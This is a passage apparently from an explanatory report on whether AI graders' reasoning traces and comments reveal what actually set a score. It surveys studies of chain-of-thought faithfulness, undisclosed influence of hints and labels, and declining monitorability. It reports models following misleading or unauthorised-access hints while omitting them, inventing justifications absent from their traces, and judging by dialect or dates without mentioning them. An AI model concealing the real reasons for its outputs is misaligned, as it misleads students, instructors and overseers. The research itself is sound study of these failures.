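| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The planted text removed the item from most lists, so these traces did affect the output. Yet when asked, the models usually gave some other reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. For the mild reasons, which are more relevant to grading, the admission rate ranged from 14% to 71%.

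These rates may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues appear to have asked the question after all 30,000 altered runs, even when the item had stayed on the list and the model had nothing to admit. They also counted an admission only if the model both restated the planted reason and presented it as its own. Correcting for both would still leave Qwen3-8B with a low rate, because it dropped the item in more than 85% of runs and hardly ever gave the planted reason.

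Suppose the instructor asks, "Why did you take off a mark for the cell wall?" The model generates new text in reply, based on the rubric, the student's answer, the score and the wording of the question. If the software doesn't pass the original trace back to the model, the reply cannot draw on it. The question also presupposes that the cell wall was the reason, which makes a reply about the cell wall likely.

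The reply can still help the instructor check the grade, for instance because it now identifies the "stiff outer layer" as the cell wall. But even if it closely matches the comment already on the screen, it doesn't independently confirm how the model arrived at the 2/4.

The experiment with the lists also complicates the contrast between easy and hard tasks. Listing famous scientists is easy enough that the models didn't need written reasoning, but a planted sentence still changed the result. In school arithmetic, the models usually recovered from planted errors. One likely explanation is that an arithmetic problem has a correct answer the model can return to, while a list of great scientists does not. The planted sentences were also orders to leave something out, which are harder to recover from than a wrong number. Essay marks, like the lists, have no correct answer to return to. A model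 may not need reasoning to give an essay 4 out of 6, but a stray sentence in the trace might still push the mark to 5.

### Which sentences matter

Even when a grade depends on the trace as a whole, an instructor reading it will want to know which sentence was decisive. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this in mathematics problems. They stopped a response before and after each step, had the model finish it about 50 times from each point, and counted how often it arrived at its original answer. The importance of a step is the difference:

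$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

V(s) is the probability of reaching the original answer from the text so far, s, and Q(s,a) is that probability after adding the next step, a. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are confident that it changes the probability by more than 0.1 in either direction.

In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to look for a mistake, in sentences that read almost alike. When it first proposed checking the problem setup again, the probability did not change. When it later suggested that the error might be in the coordinates of a point, the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%.

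Consequential steps were rare. They were more common on hard competition problems than on easy ones, consistent with the work on task difficulty. Larger models did better mostly because the correct answer was already likely before the first step. The same was true of a model that generated a long trace before answering. With the trace, the share of responses in which the correct answer was likely throughout rose from 24% to 61%.

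Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the maximum score that measurement noise allowed. A model trained for this task came close to that maximum when the final answer was wrong but stayed far below it when the answer was right. So the decisive step may be easier to find in reasoning that leads to a wrong grade, but someone checking a grade doesn't yet know whether it is wrong. The readers in the experiment were language models, and human instructors may do better or worse.

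The order of the sentences may matter less than a reader would assume. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) found that accuracy stayed close to the original when the sentences of a chain of thought were shuffled, across eight model configurations and three sets of questions. Shuffling individual words lowered accuracy much more, though keeping even short runs of words together recovered much of the loss. So an answer can depend on the text's contents without depending on the argument the sentences appear to make. In a grading trace, "the student never mentions the cell wall" could lower the score in the same way wherever it appeared. This is less troubling for a rubric than for a proof, because rubric points don't have to follow from one another.

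### When a model cannot do without the text

The best evidence in favour of reading traces comes from tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning. According to Du and colleagues, a 2025 paper led by Emmons found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested the same idea and got striking results.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested three models on mathematics problems that they consistently failed to solve, and gave them a clue to each answer. The simplest clues gave the answer away, while harder ones hid it in a puzzle. One puzzle was an email exchange about a donkey eating a piece of pasta, in which the reader had to solve a riddle and then add 4. The researchers first measured whether each model could decode a clue without writing anything. If a model answered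 the problem correctly, it must have used the clue, and the researchers could check whether the trace showed this.

Among 21,272 runs in which decoding the clue required written reasoning, METR found only three where the model plausibly neither set out its main steps nor mentioned the clue. This test was lenient, since a trace passed if it contained the calculation the clue called for, even if the model attributed the numbers to a dream. Traces often failed a stricter test that required the model to acknowledge the clue, even when the clue was complex.

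METR also gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the trace, but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the solutions that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did about as well when the solver could understand the clue without reasoning. A trace can therefore reveal the real cause of an answer even when it doesn't state it.

That last result may transfer poorly to grading. An honest solution to a very hard mathematics problem takes pages of work, so a trace that reaches the right number without it looks odd. Marking an essay requires no comparable body of work whose absence would be obvious. The researchers also had to prompt the models unnaturally to make them use the clues reliably, and this may have encouraged the models to mention the clues. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes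 that a model's need for the reasoning is enough to make monitoring work.

Models need visible text for a shrinking range of tasks. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the tests had managed problems of about six minutes. A rougher estimate on a broader set of tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, also supports this trend.

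OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, the initial stage of training on text. If that link holds, the ability should keep growing as models improve, and OpenAI's researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

### From mathematics problems to student work

None of the experiments above involved marking student work, so applying their results to AI graders requires inference. The most useful question about a grading task is whether the model could do it without writing out its reasoning.

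A model may well need written reasoning to mark a long physics derivation. If a student copies a number wrongly from the question, a careful marker has to recalculate each later line with the wrong value to see whether the student's method was otherwise sound. A model that cannot do this silently has to write down the intermediate results, and an instructor who finds a mistake in them has probably found the cause of a wrong score. Displayed reasoning is most informative in this case. However, fewer derivations require written steps with each new model, and a school-level problem may already be too short to need them.

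A holistic essay mark, meaning one overall score with no separate criteria, probably depends less on the reasoning. A model can generate a plausible score straight after reading the essay, so its paragraphs about structure and evidence may be performative in Boppana and colleagues' sense. But because an essay mark has no single correct value, the reasoning text could also easily sway it, as it did the lists of scientists. The research doesn't show which effect is stronger.

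The plant-cell question falls in between. Each criterion takes one short judgment, which current models can surely make without writing out their reasoning. A full-mark answer leaves little to decide, so its score probably won't depend on the trace. An answer like "The stiff outer layer holds it in" is harder to judge, and a sentence in the trace that credits or overlooks it could change the score. AI graders also make most of their mistakes on borderline answers like this one.

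### A truncation test on 100 answers

A school or developer can find out whether a particular grader's scores depend on its reasoning. Suppose a department runs a downloadable model, which gives it the full reasoning traces, and has saved the traces and scores for 100 answers to the plant-cell question. An instructor has also marked all 100 without seeing the AI's scores. The numbers that follow are invented.

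The tester first deletes any sentence in the traces that states a total, such as "so this is 2/4", because the model could copy that total. The tester then gives the model the rubric, the student's answer and part of the saved trace, and has it produce a score without further reasoning.

| Share of the trace kept | Scores that match the original |
|---|---|
| All of it | 96 of 100 |
| Three quarters | 91 |
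| Half | 80 |
| One quarter | 74 |
| None | 71 |

In the first row, the control, four scores changed even with the full trace in place, either through randomness or because the stated totals were missing. With no trace, 29 scores changed. Sampling error on that figure is about nine points either way, so the difference from the control is too large to be explained by sampling error. Lanham and colleagues' measure is about 0.18 for the whole table. It would be 0.04 if every row had matched the control.

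The middle rows need more careful interpretation for grading than for multiple-choice questions. A trace that stops after crediting the first two criteria looks just like a complete argument for 2/4, so the cut itself may lower the score. Comparing the full trace with no trace avoids this problem, and a tester with little time could run only those two conditions.

Next the tester splits the answers by the instructor's marks. Sixty answers deserved either full marks or none, and 5 of their scores changed, which is hard to distinguish from the control. The other 40 were partly correct, and 24 of their scores changed. For this grader, the reasoning would matter mainly on partly correct answers, and an average over all 100 answers would not show this.

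Comparing the scores with the instructor's marks also shows whether the reasoning improves accuracy. Suppose the original scores match the marks on 78 answers and the scores without a trace match on 74. Of the 29 scores that changed, 13 were right only with the trace, 9 were right only without it, and 7 were wrong both ways. The trace affected the grades considerably but made them only slightly more accurate, much as with the logic questions in Lanham and colleagues' study.

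To test whether a particular statement affects the score, the tester can return to the 24 partly correct answers and reverse one statement in each trace, as Barez and colleagues propose, so that the statement supports credit for the cell wall. The tester then deletes everything after it and lets the model continue, several times per answer because the output varies between runs. If the score usually rises from 2 to 3, an instructor who corrects that statement is correcting something that affected the grade. If it stays at 2, the instructor should look elsewhere for the fault, perhaps in the wording of the rubric.

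The test requires the raw trace. Cutting a summary doesn't work, because the summary never influenced the score. If the supplier withholds the trace, a developer can ask the model for a rationale before the score and cut that instead. It is better to switch off any hidden reasoning first, because a verdict reached there could keep the score the same however much of the visible rationale the developer removes.

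## Whether the reasoning mentions what changed the grade

A grade can depend on the displayed reasoning and still have a cause that the reasoning leaves out. Suppose an AI grader gives an essay 4 out of 6 because its reasoning includes the judgment that the evidence is thin, and it made that judgment only because the student writes in dialect. A truncation test would correctly show that the score depends on the reasoning. The instructor would read a reason that did lower the score, but would not learn that the dialect led to it.

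Researchers look for omissions like this with a cue experiment. A cue is a detail that should make no difference to the output, such as the name at the top of an essay. The tester runs the model on the same material with and without the cue and notes which outputs change. For those outputs, the tester then checks whether the reasoning mentions the cue. The result is a disclosure rate:

$$D = \frac{\text{changed outputs whose reasoning mentions the cue}}{\text{all outputs that the cue changed}}$$

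Suppose a grader scores 200 essays twice, the second time with a note on each essay saying that the student is repeating the course. If 40 scores change and the comments on 6 of those essays mention the note, the disclosure rate is 15%. Some of those scores would probably have changed without the note, and in those cases there was no influence to disclose. A careful tester therefore also has the grader score the essays twice without the note, to see how many scores change by chance.

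### Hints about the right answer

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Turpin's team added misleading features to prompts for difficult reasoning tasks, such as a pattern in the position of the answers or a suggestion from an authority figure. These features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

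Two years later, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models (summarised by the company in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, 2025). One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. Another was an answer in fake metadata, and a third was a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, along with an answer. Some hints were correct and others deliberately wrong. When a hint had affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's trace 39% of the time.

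The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When the researchers trained Claude to make better use of its reasoning on hard mathematics and coding problems, it mentioned the hint more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

Anthropic concedes that quizzes with planted hints are contrived, and that these questions were too easy to require written reasoning. In METR's experiments, the model had to decode a clue in writing, and its traces almost always revealed the clue. This suggests that traces would be more faithful on harder tasks, but it offers little reassurance about grading, because a model can respond to a student's name or dialect without working anything out in writing.

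Later work found higher rates and large differences between models. Young gave 12 downloadable reasoning models 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, with hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The answer switched to the hinted option in 10,276 runs with a text hint. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning in 69.7% of these runs as acknowledging the hint as a reason for the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the figure Chen and colleagues had reported. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the supplier may have updated the model, and the new judge may have accepted more as an acknowledgment.

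In August 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a broader replication on the forum LessWrong. A person designed the experiments and an automated research system ran them on thirty models. Redwood found that newer models still used the hints, although less often than older models when the hint was wrong. Anthropic had written in its documentation for several Claude models that such tests no longer worked because newer models had largely stopped using the hints. In one of Redwood's tests, a black square marked the answers in ten worked examples and then marked a wrong option in the real question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the marked option on 24% of the questions that counted.

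The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more than most, and their reasoning rarely mentioned the hints. However, all the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models in the test show only a summary of the trace, so Redwood had to judge the summary together with the visible answer. The summary may have left out a hint that the trace mentioned, so the figures are hard to compare with those for older models. This matters less to an instructor, who could also see only the summary and the answer.

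In all thirty models, the reasoning mentioned a correct hint less often than a wrong one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because Redwood could test correct hints only on questions a model had first got wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second attempt without any help. After Redwood dropped the questions where this happened, the median gap was still 19 points. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

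One possible reason is that a wrong hint contradicts the rest of the reasoning, so the model has to explain it in the trace, while a correct hint does not. If so, essay grading may be an unfavourable case for checking grades by reading the reasoning. A student's dialect might move a score from 5 to 4 when the model could have written a sensible argument for either, and the model would not need to mention the dialect in the trace.

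### The trace and the visible answer

Many grading products show the instructor a rationale from the model's answer but not the reasoning trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examines 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models followed a misleading hint. To see how much is hidden when only the answer is shown, Young searched the traces and answers separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

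| Hint mentioned in the trace | Hint mentioned in the answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The trace mentioned the hint in nearly nine out of ten cases, and the answer mentioned it in about one out of three. Answers almost never mentioned a hint that the trace had left out.

The real gap is probably smaller. Young's keywords included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can easily turn up by chance in a trace of several thousand words. Also, the models with the widest gaps often gave only a letter as their visible answer. GPT-OSS-120B's answers never mentioned a hint, but an answer of just "B" contains no reasoning that could mention one. A grader that has to write a comment is probably more like DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3.5-27B, whose answers mentioned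 the hint in 72.5% and 79.9% of cases.

Longer answers could also give reasons that were missing from the trace. On a question about diabetic patients and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's trace gave a medical reason for option B, but the hint pointed to D. The visible answer then justified D with a plausible explanation about dilute urine that was not in the trace. A grading comment could likewise criticise an essay for a weakness that does not appear in the trace.

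### Labels on texts that a language model compares

A hint that names the correct option has no close counterpart in essay marking. Two studies of LLM judges, which are language models that rate or compare texts, are closer to essay marking. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of factual explanations written for lay readers and 100 pairs of short stories. After the two texts, the prompt gave a label for each. In some runs the labels dated the texts to 1950 or 2025, and in others they attributed the texts to a human, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the labels and changed nothing else.

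They report a verdict shift rate, which for the dates is

$$\mathrm{VSR} = P(\text{first chosen} \mid \text{new, old}) - P(\text{first chosen} \mid \text{old, new})$$

The words after the bar are the labels on the first and second text. With the 2025 label on the first explanation and the 1950 label on the second, GPT-4o chose the first in 72 of 100 pairs. After the swap it chose the first in 42. The shift is 30 points, which means that at least 30 verdicts changed. (More may have changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel out.)

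The second measure, the cue acknowledgment rate, is the share of the model's reasons that mention the label. It was zero for both models, both sets of texts and every label. The reasons referred to qualities such as clarity and completeness.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education, again with 100 pairs for each condition. The table gives the results on the stories for two kinds of label. A positive shift favours the text labelled as new or as written by an educated author.

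| Judge | Shift, date | Reasons that mention the date | Shift, education | Reasons that mention education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Swapping the dates changed at least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 100 verdicts. An instructor reading the model's reasons would have found only literary criticism, with no mention of a date.

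Mentions were more common on the factual explanations. There, Qwen3-235B shifted by 32 points in favour of the newer text, and 57% of its reasons mentioned the date. A date is arguably relevant to a factual text, since an explanation from 1950 may be outdated, so a model can cite it as a respectable reason more easily than it could for a story. But relevance can't be the whole explanation, because 46% of Qwen3's reasons on the factual texts also mentioned the author's ethnicity, which is plainly irrelevant. Swapping the ethnicity labels moved its choices by only 3 points, so a mention is weak evidence that a cue changed the result. If a grading comment refers to a student's background, the instructor has good reason to investigate, but may find that the grade would have been the same without that information.

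These results apply only partly to grading. The judges are older models, and the two papers are not independent, because the later one repeats some of the earlier one's GPT-4o figures. A choice between two texts is probably easier to sway than a score against a rubric, because a slight push can reverse a close choice without being enough to move a score by a whole point. The acknowledgment rate also covers all of a judge's reasons, including those for choices that the labels didn't change. Qwen3's 57% therefore doesn't measure how often it acknowledged the labels when they changed its choice, although a rate of zero across all choices would also mean zero for the changed ones.

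The output format matters too. Both prompts asked for a JSON object with the verdict in the first field and "a brief explanation of why this response is better" in the second. The model had therefore made its choice before it began explaining, and the wording encouraged it to comment on the text itself. Reasoning generated before the verdict might have mentioned the labels more often. Still, some AI graders return a score and a short justification in much the same form, and the experiment is a fair model of those graders.

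A cue can also alter the comment and leave the verdict alone. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had LLM judges compare summaries under true, false and meaningless labels. For pairs where a false label did not change the verdict, they measured how much the explanation had changed:

$$\delta(x,y) = \frac{1-\cos(x,y)}{2}$$

Here x and y are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the two explanations, and δ runs from 0 for identical explanations to 1 for maximally different ones. Tapwal and colleagues report that false and meaningless labels had substantial effects overall. Two students with equally good essays could get the same score but different criticism because of a label, and comparing their scores would not reveal the difference in criticism.

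### What counts as a mention

Every disclosure rate depends on how the researchers decide whether a text mentions the cue. With thousands of traces to read, they usually leave the decision to software. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 runs. A search for 38 fixed patterns, such as "the professor suggested", gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to vote on the texts that matched no pattern raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to decide whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

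For some hints the methods disagreed far more than these averages suggest:

| What the hint told the model | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert professor favours this option | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You chose this option in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata list this option | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |
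| The automated marking system expects this option | 80.6% | 77.7% |

With the professor hint, 883 texts passed under the panel method and failed under Claude Sonnet 4, while only 2 did the reverse. Most of the 883 mentioned the professor, but the methods differed on whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion or the text only referred to it in passing. The choice of method also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the panel method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4.

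It can be hard to decide whether a trace discloses a real influence, as an example from Redwood's replication shows. DeepSeek-R1 chose option B on a contract law question, and its reasoning contained both a legal argument for B and a remark that the metadata gave B and that it should align with that. Claude 3 Opus, acting as judge, counted this as disclosing a real influence, while Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the legal argument would have led to B anyway. Redwood measured a disclosure rate for DeepSeek-R1 close to Chen and colleagues' original figure with Claude 3 Opus as judge, and a much higher rate with Opus 4.8. At least some of the apparent improvement since 2025 may therefore come from differences between the judges.

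The lenient count is more useful to an instructor, because a comment that mentions a student's dialect at all, even to deny that it mattered, shows the instructor what to check. Raw traces do fairly well by that count, since nearly every trace that followed the professor also mentioned the professor. This is a good reason to display them, but the largest suppliers withhold them.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

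Zaman and Srivastava accept that models often leave out the hint. Like Barez and colleagues, they point out that a model computes along many routes at once, but they conclude that a trace can omit an influence and still be accurate about what it includes.

One study tested three small instruction-tuned models with three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, metadata, and black squares beside the answers. At least 80% of the traces that followed a hint counted as unfaithful when judged only by whether they mentioned it. Some of these traces passed other tests of faithfulness. For example, replacing the trace with dots, as in Lanham and colleagues' filler test, changed some answers.

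Next they asked whether the models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They sampled 128 responses to each question and calculated how likely it is that at least one of k responses mentions the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

In this formula, n is the number of responses that followed the hint and c is the number of those that mention it. With the professor hint and k = 16, the measure reached about 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. For the metadata and black-squares hints, taking more samples hardly raised it. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many responses omit the professor because their reasoning is incomplete, and that their measure can separate these cases from those where the model never mentions the hint, however many responses are sampled.

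The high figure is less reassuring for grading because an instructor normally sees only one comment per essay. If 16 of 128 responses mention a cue, faithful@16 is about 0.90, but a single response has only a one in eight chance of mentioning it. Generating and reading 16 comments per essay would improve the odds for some cues, but it would use up most of the time the AI grader was supposed to save.

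Their third experiment bears most directly on the essay with the "thin" evidence. They separated two routes by which a hint can affect an answer:

$$\mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\,]$$
$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\,]$$

Here p is the probability of the hinted answer, x is the question without the hint, and x_h is the question with it. The traces c and c_h come from the runs without and with the hint. The first line, the natural direct effect, is the change in p when the question gains the hint but the trace stays c. The second, the natural indirect effect, is the change in p when the question has no hint but c_h replaces c. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and task, so the hint had shaped the trace and the trace had affected the answer, even though the traces never mentioned the professor.

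In grading, x would be an essay in standard English and x_h the same essay in dialect. Suppose the grader's trace for the dialect version calls the evidence thin, and adding that trace to the standard version lowers its score from 5 to 4. The remark about evidence would then have lowered the score, and Zaman and Srivastava would be right to reject the idea that it was only a justification after the fact.

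That doesn't help an instructor looking for bias. The student has lost a point because of dialect, but the comment attributes the loss to the student's use of evidence. If the instructor responds by rewriting the rubric's line on evidence, the grader may well keep marking down the same students.

The distinction has some practical value. When a bias works through a claim in the comment, such as that the evidence is inadequate, the instructor can reread the essay, find that the evidence is adequate and restore the point without learning about the dialect. When the bias affects the grade without working through the comment, the comment may contain nothing to correct. In the published version of their paper, which adds reasoning models, Zaman and Srivastava argue only that missing hint words alone do not prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful.

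### Dialect, names, earlier marks and length

Research on AI graders has concentrated on the first half of the cue experiment, the change in the score. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote answers to 20 mathematics questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay prompts. They then rewrote each answer in three ways: with grammatical errors, in informal language, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two downloadable models scored all the answers, including the originals, from 1 to 10. The prompt told them not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English.

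| Change to the essay | Average points lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Average points lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, most of the changes had no detectable effect. Such changes may therefore affect the grade less on a question with fixed points to award, like the one about the plant cell, than on an essay with a single overall mark.

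Some of the lost points may have been fair. Rewriting an argument in slang can make it vaguer, and Jadhav and colleagues had no independent marker to confirm that the essays were still equally good. But nearly two points out of ten is a large deduction from a grader told to ignore style.

Each score came with a brief justification. Jadhav and colleagues analyse the scores but don't report how many justifications mention style. The share could well be low, because citing informal language would openly contradict the prompt, whereas remarking on weak development would not.

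The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, scored identical student writing differently when the accompanying profile suggested a different race, social class or educational background. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that language models reviewing scientific papers gave higher ratings to authors from prestigious institutions and to senior researchers. A more sensitive score showed preferences even where the final ratings looked neutral.

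A grader that ignores names may still respond to dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several ways of signalling the same identity to a model. For race, a single cue contradicted the majority of cues about which group did better in 32.4% of cases. Dialect departed from the majority in six of nine comparisons, while names rarely did. Schools often hide names before marking, but this would not remove cues in the prose itself. An instructor who finds no mention of a student's name or background in the comments has also learned little about whether dialect affected the grade.

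When a student resubmits work, the software can pass the earlier mark to the grader. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests the effect of this on rubric scores from 0 to 5. Before a model scored a piece of work, the researchers showed it an earlier score drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. This score carried no information about the work, yet the paper concludes that earlier scores compromise the independence of later ones. Along with the score, the researchers told the model that the work was a revision and which attempt it was, so the score alone may not account for the whole effect.

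The closest evidence on disclosure comes from Young's hint claiming that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. This hint had the lowest disclosure rate of the five text hints, at 35.5% by Claude Sonnet 4's count. If graders behave similarly, their comments on a resubmitted essay will often attribute a low mark to the essay's faults without mentioning the old mark.

Length is harder to study because a longer answer may deserve more points. Tapwal and colleagues avoided this problem by using identical summaries, and found that cues of wordiness and confidence still shifted both the verdicts and the explanations. Disclosure is also hard to define here. If a grader favours long essays and its comment calls one "thorough", whether that counts as mentioning the length depends on how strict the reader is. The instructor would probably take it as praise for the content.

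Cue experiments also cover only the cues that researchers thought to vary. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) addresses this with an automated search. Language models propose factors that might matter, create versions of the input that differ in each factor, and check whether the reasoning cites that factor as a justification. Among other biases, the search found one in Claude Sonnet 4's decisions on loan applications. The search examines the chain of thought without assuming that it records how the model reached its decision.

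## Whether the criteria and quotations cited determine the score

Many AI graders organize their comments by criterion and quote the essay to support each judgment. Suppose an essay on school uniforms comes back with 5/6 for grammar, 3/6 for argument and 4/6 overall. The comment under "argument" quotes the student's line "everyone knows uniforms save money" and points out that the student gives no evidence for it. An instructor will naturally assume that the grader judged grammar and argument separately, that the unsupported line lowered the argument score, and that the two scores produced the 4.

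Each of these assumptions can be false even if the whole comment is true. The grader may have chosen the 4 from a general impression and then filled in criterion scores to match. In that case, the student would rework the argument for little benefit, and an instructor who raised the argument score would be correcting a number that did not affect the total.

### From criterion scores to the total

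If ordinary code adds up the criterion scores, the total has to follow from them. When the model generates the overall score as well, nothing guarantees this. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) introduced a test of the connection, called schematic adherence. An LLM judge scores many texts on several criteria and also gives each text an overall verdict. The tester then looks for the weights that best predict the verdicts from the judge's own criterion scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) sets out the calculation:

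$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here o_i is the overall verdict on text i, f_ij is the text's score on criterion j, β_j is the weight of that criterion, and ε_i is the part of the verdict not predicted by the criteria. The tester also tries a version with squares and products of the criterion scores, in case the criteria interact, and keeps whichever version fits better. The result is R², the share of the variation in the verdicts explained by the criterion scores.

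R² ranged from 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Neither kind of formula, applied to the DeepSeek model's own criterion scores, explained more than a tenth of the variation in its verdicts. Some of the unexplained variation may be random differences between runs. These judges were rating chatbot answers, so the figures may not apply to essays.

*What makes the whole?* reports R² values between 0.755 and 0.934 for four models judging summaries, dialogues and essays, but a high R² did not mean that the scores responded when the researchers made a text worse on one trait at a time. The structure imposed by the rubric explained 17 times as much of the variation in how the trait scores combined as the choice of model did. A neat breakdown may therefore reflect the rubric's structure more than how the model judges.

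A total can also follow the criterion scores closely because a single impression produced all of them. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* found correlations above 0.93 between scores on supposedly different criteria. If the scores for grammar and argument nearly always rise and fall together, any weighted average of them will predict the total well, even if the model never judged the two separately.

### The halo effect

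In educational measurement, the halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression influences the scores for separate traits. For example, a marker who enjoys an essay may be lenient about its grammar. Researchers have documented the effect in human markers for decades.

When a language model scores every criterion in one output, each score may affect the ones after it, because the earlier scores are already in the text when the model computes the next. For example, a 5 for argument may become more likely once the output contains "Grammar: 5".

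Halo is hard to measure because good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, dealt with this by fitting a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. Without halo, the differences between actual and predicted scores should be unrelated across criteria. If a judge that scores an essay higher than predicted for grammar also tends to score it higher than predicted for argument, these differences will correlate.

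Sunkavalli had twelve language models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on five criteria. The average correlation between the remainders was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across individual models. Six of the cheaper models then scored 125 essays again, with a separate request for each criterion. The median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models showed a drop. This second test was a small addition to the original plan. The models had no room to write reasons, and Sunkavalli notes that models that write a rationale first may behave differently.

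Scoring criteria separately can also bring the scores closer to those of human markers. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B score student essays from three writing tasks, each with four or five criteria. The model scored all the criteria in a single request in one condition, and each criterion in its own request in the other. Agreement here means how similarly the model and the humans ranked the essays.

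| Model | Criteria with better agreement when scored separately | Criteria with better agreement when scored together | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11 | 0 | 2 |

Separate scoring clearly helped Llama, but the results for GPT-4o were mixed. The differences were modest, at most about 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The effect was much larger when the models checked chatbot answers against a list of yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o's agreement with humans was 0.17 when it answered all the questions at once and 0.46 when it answered them separately. Llama's figures were almost the same. Huynh and colleagues report that answering the questions together skewed the models' answers heavily towards "yes". The plant-cell rubric is also a short list of yes-or-no points, so a grader that marks all four together might credit the build-up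 of pressure partly because it has just credited the cell wall.

Huynh and colleagues attribute the difference to confirmation bias, in which an early judgment reinforces itself as the task goes on. The halo effect would produce much the same pattern, and measuring agreement with humans cannot distinguish the two. A criterion's position in the prompt can also affect its score, as it did in 58 of 60 tests when *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rearranged the criteria for judging stories and summaries.

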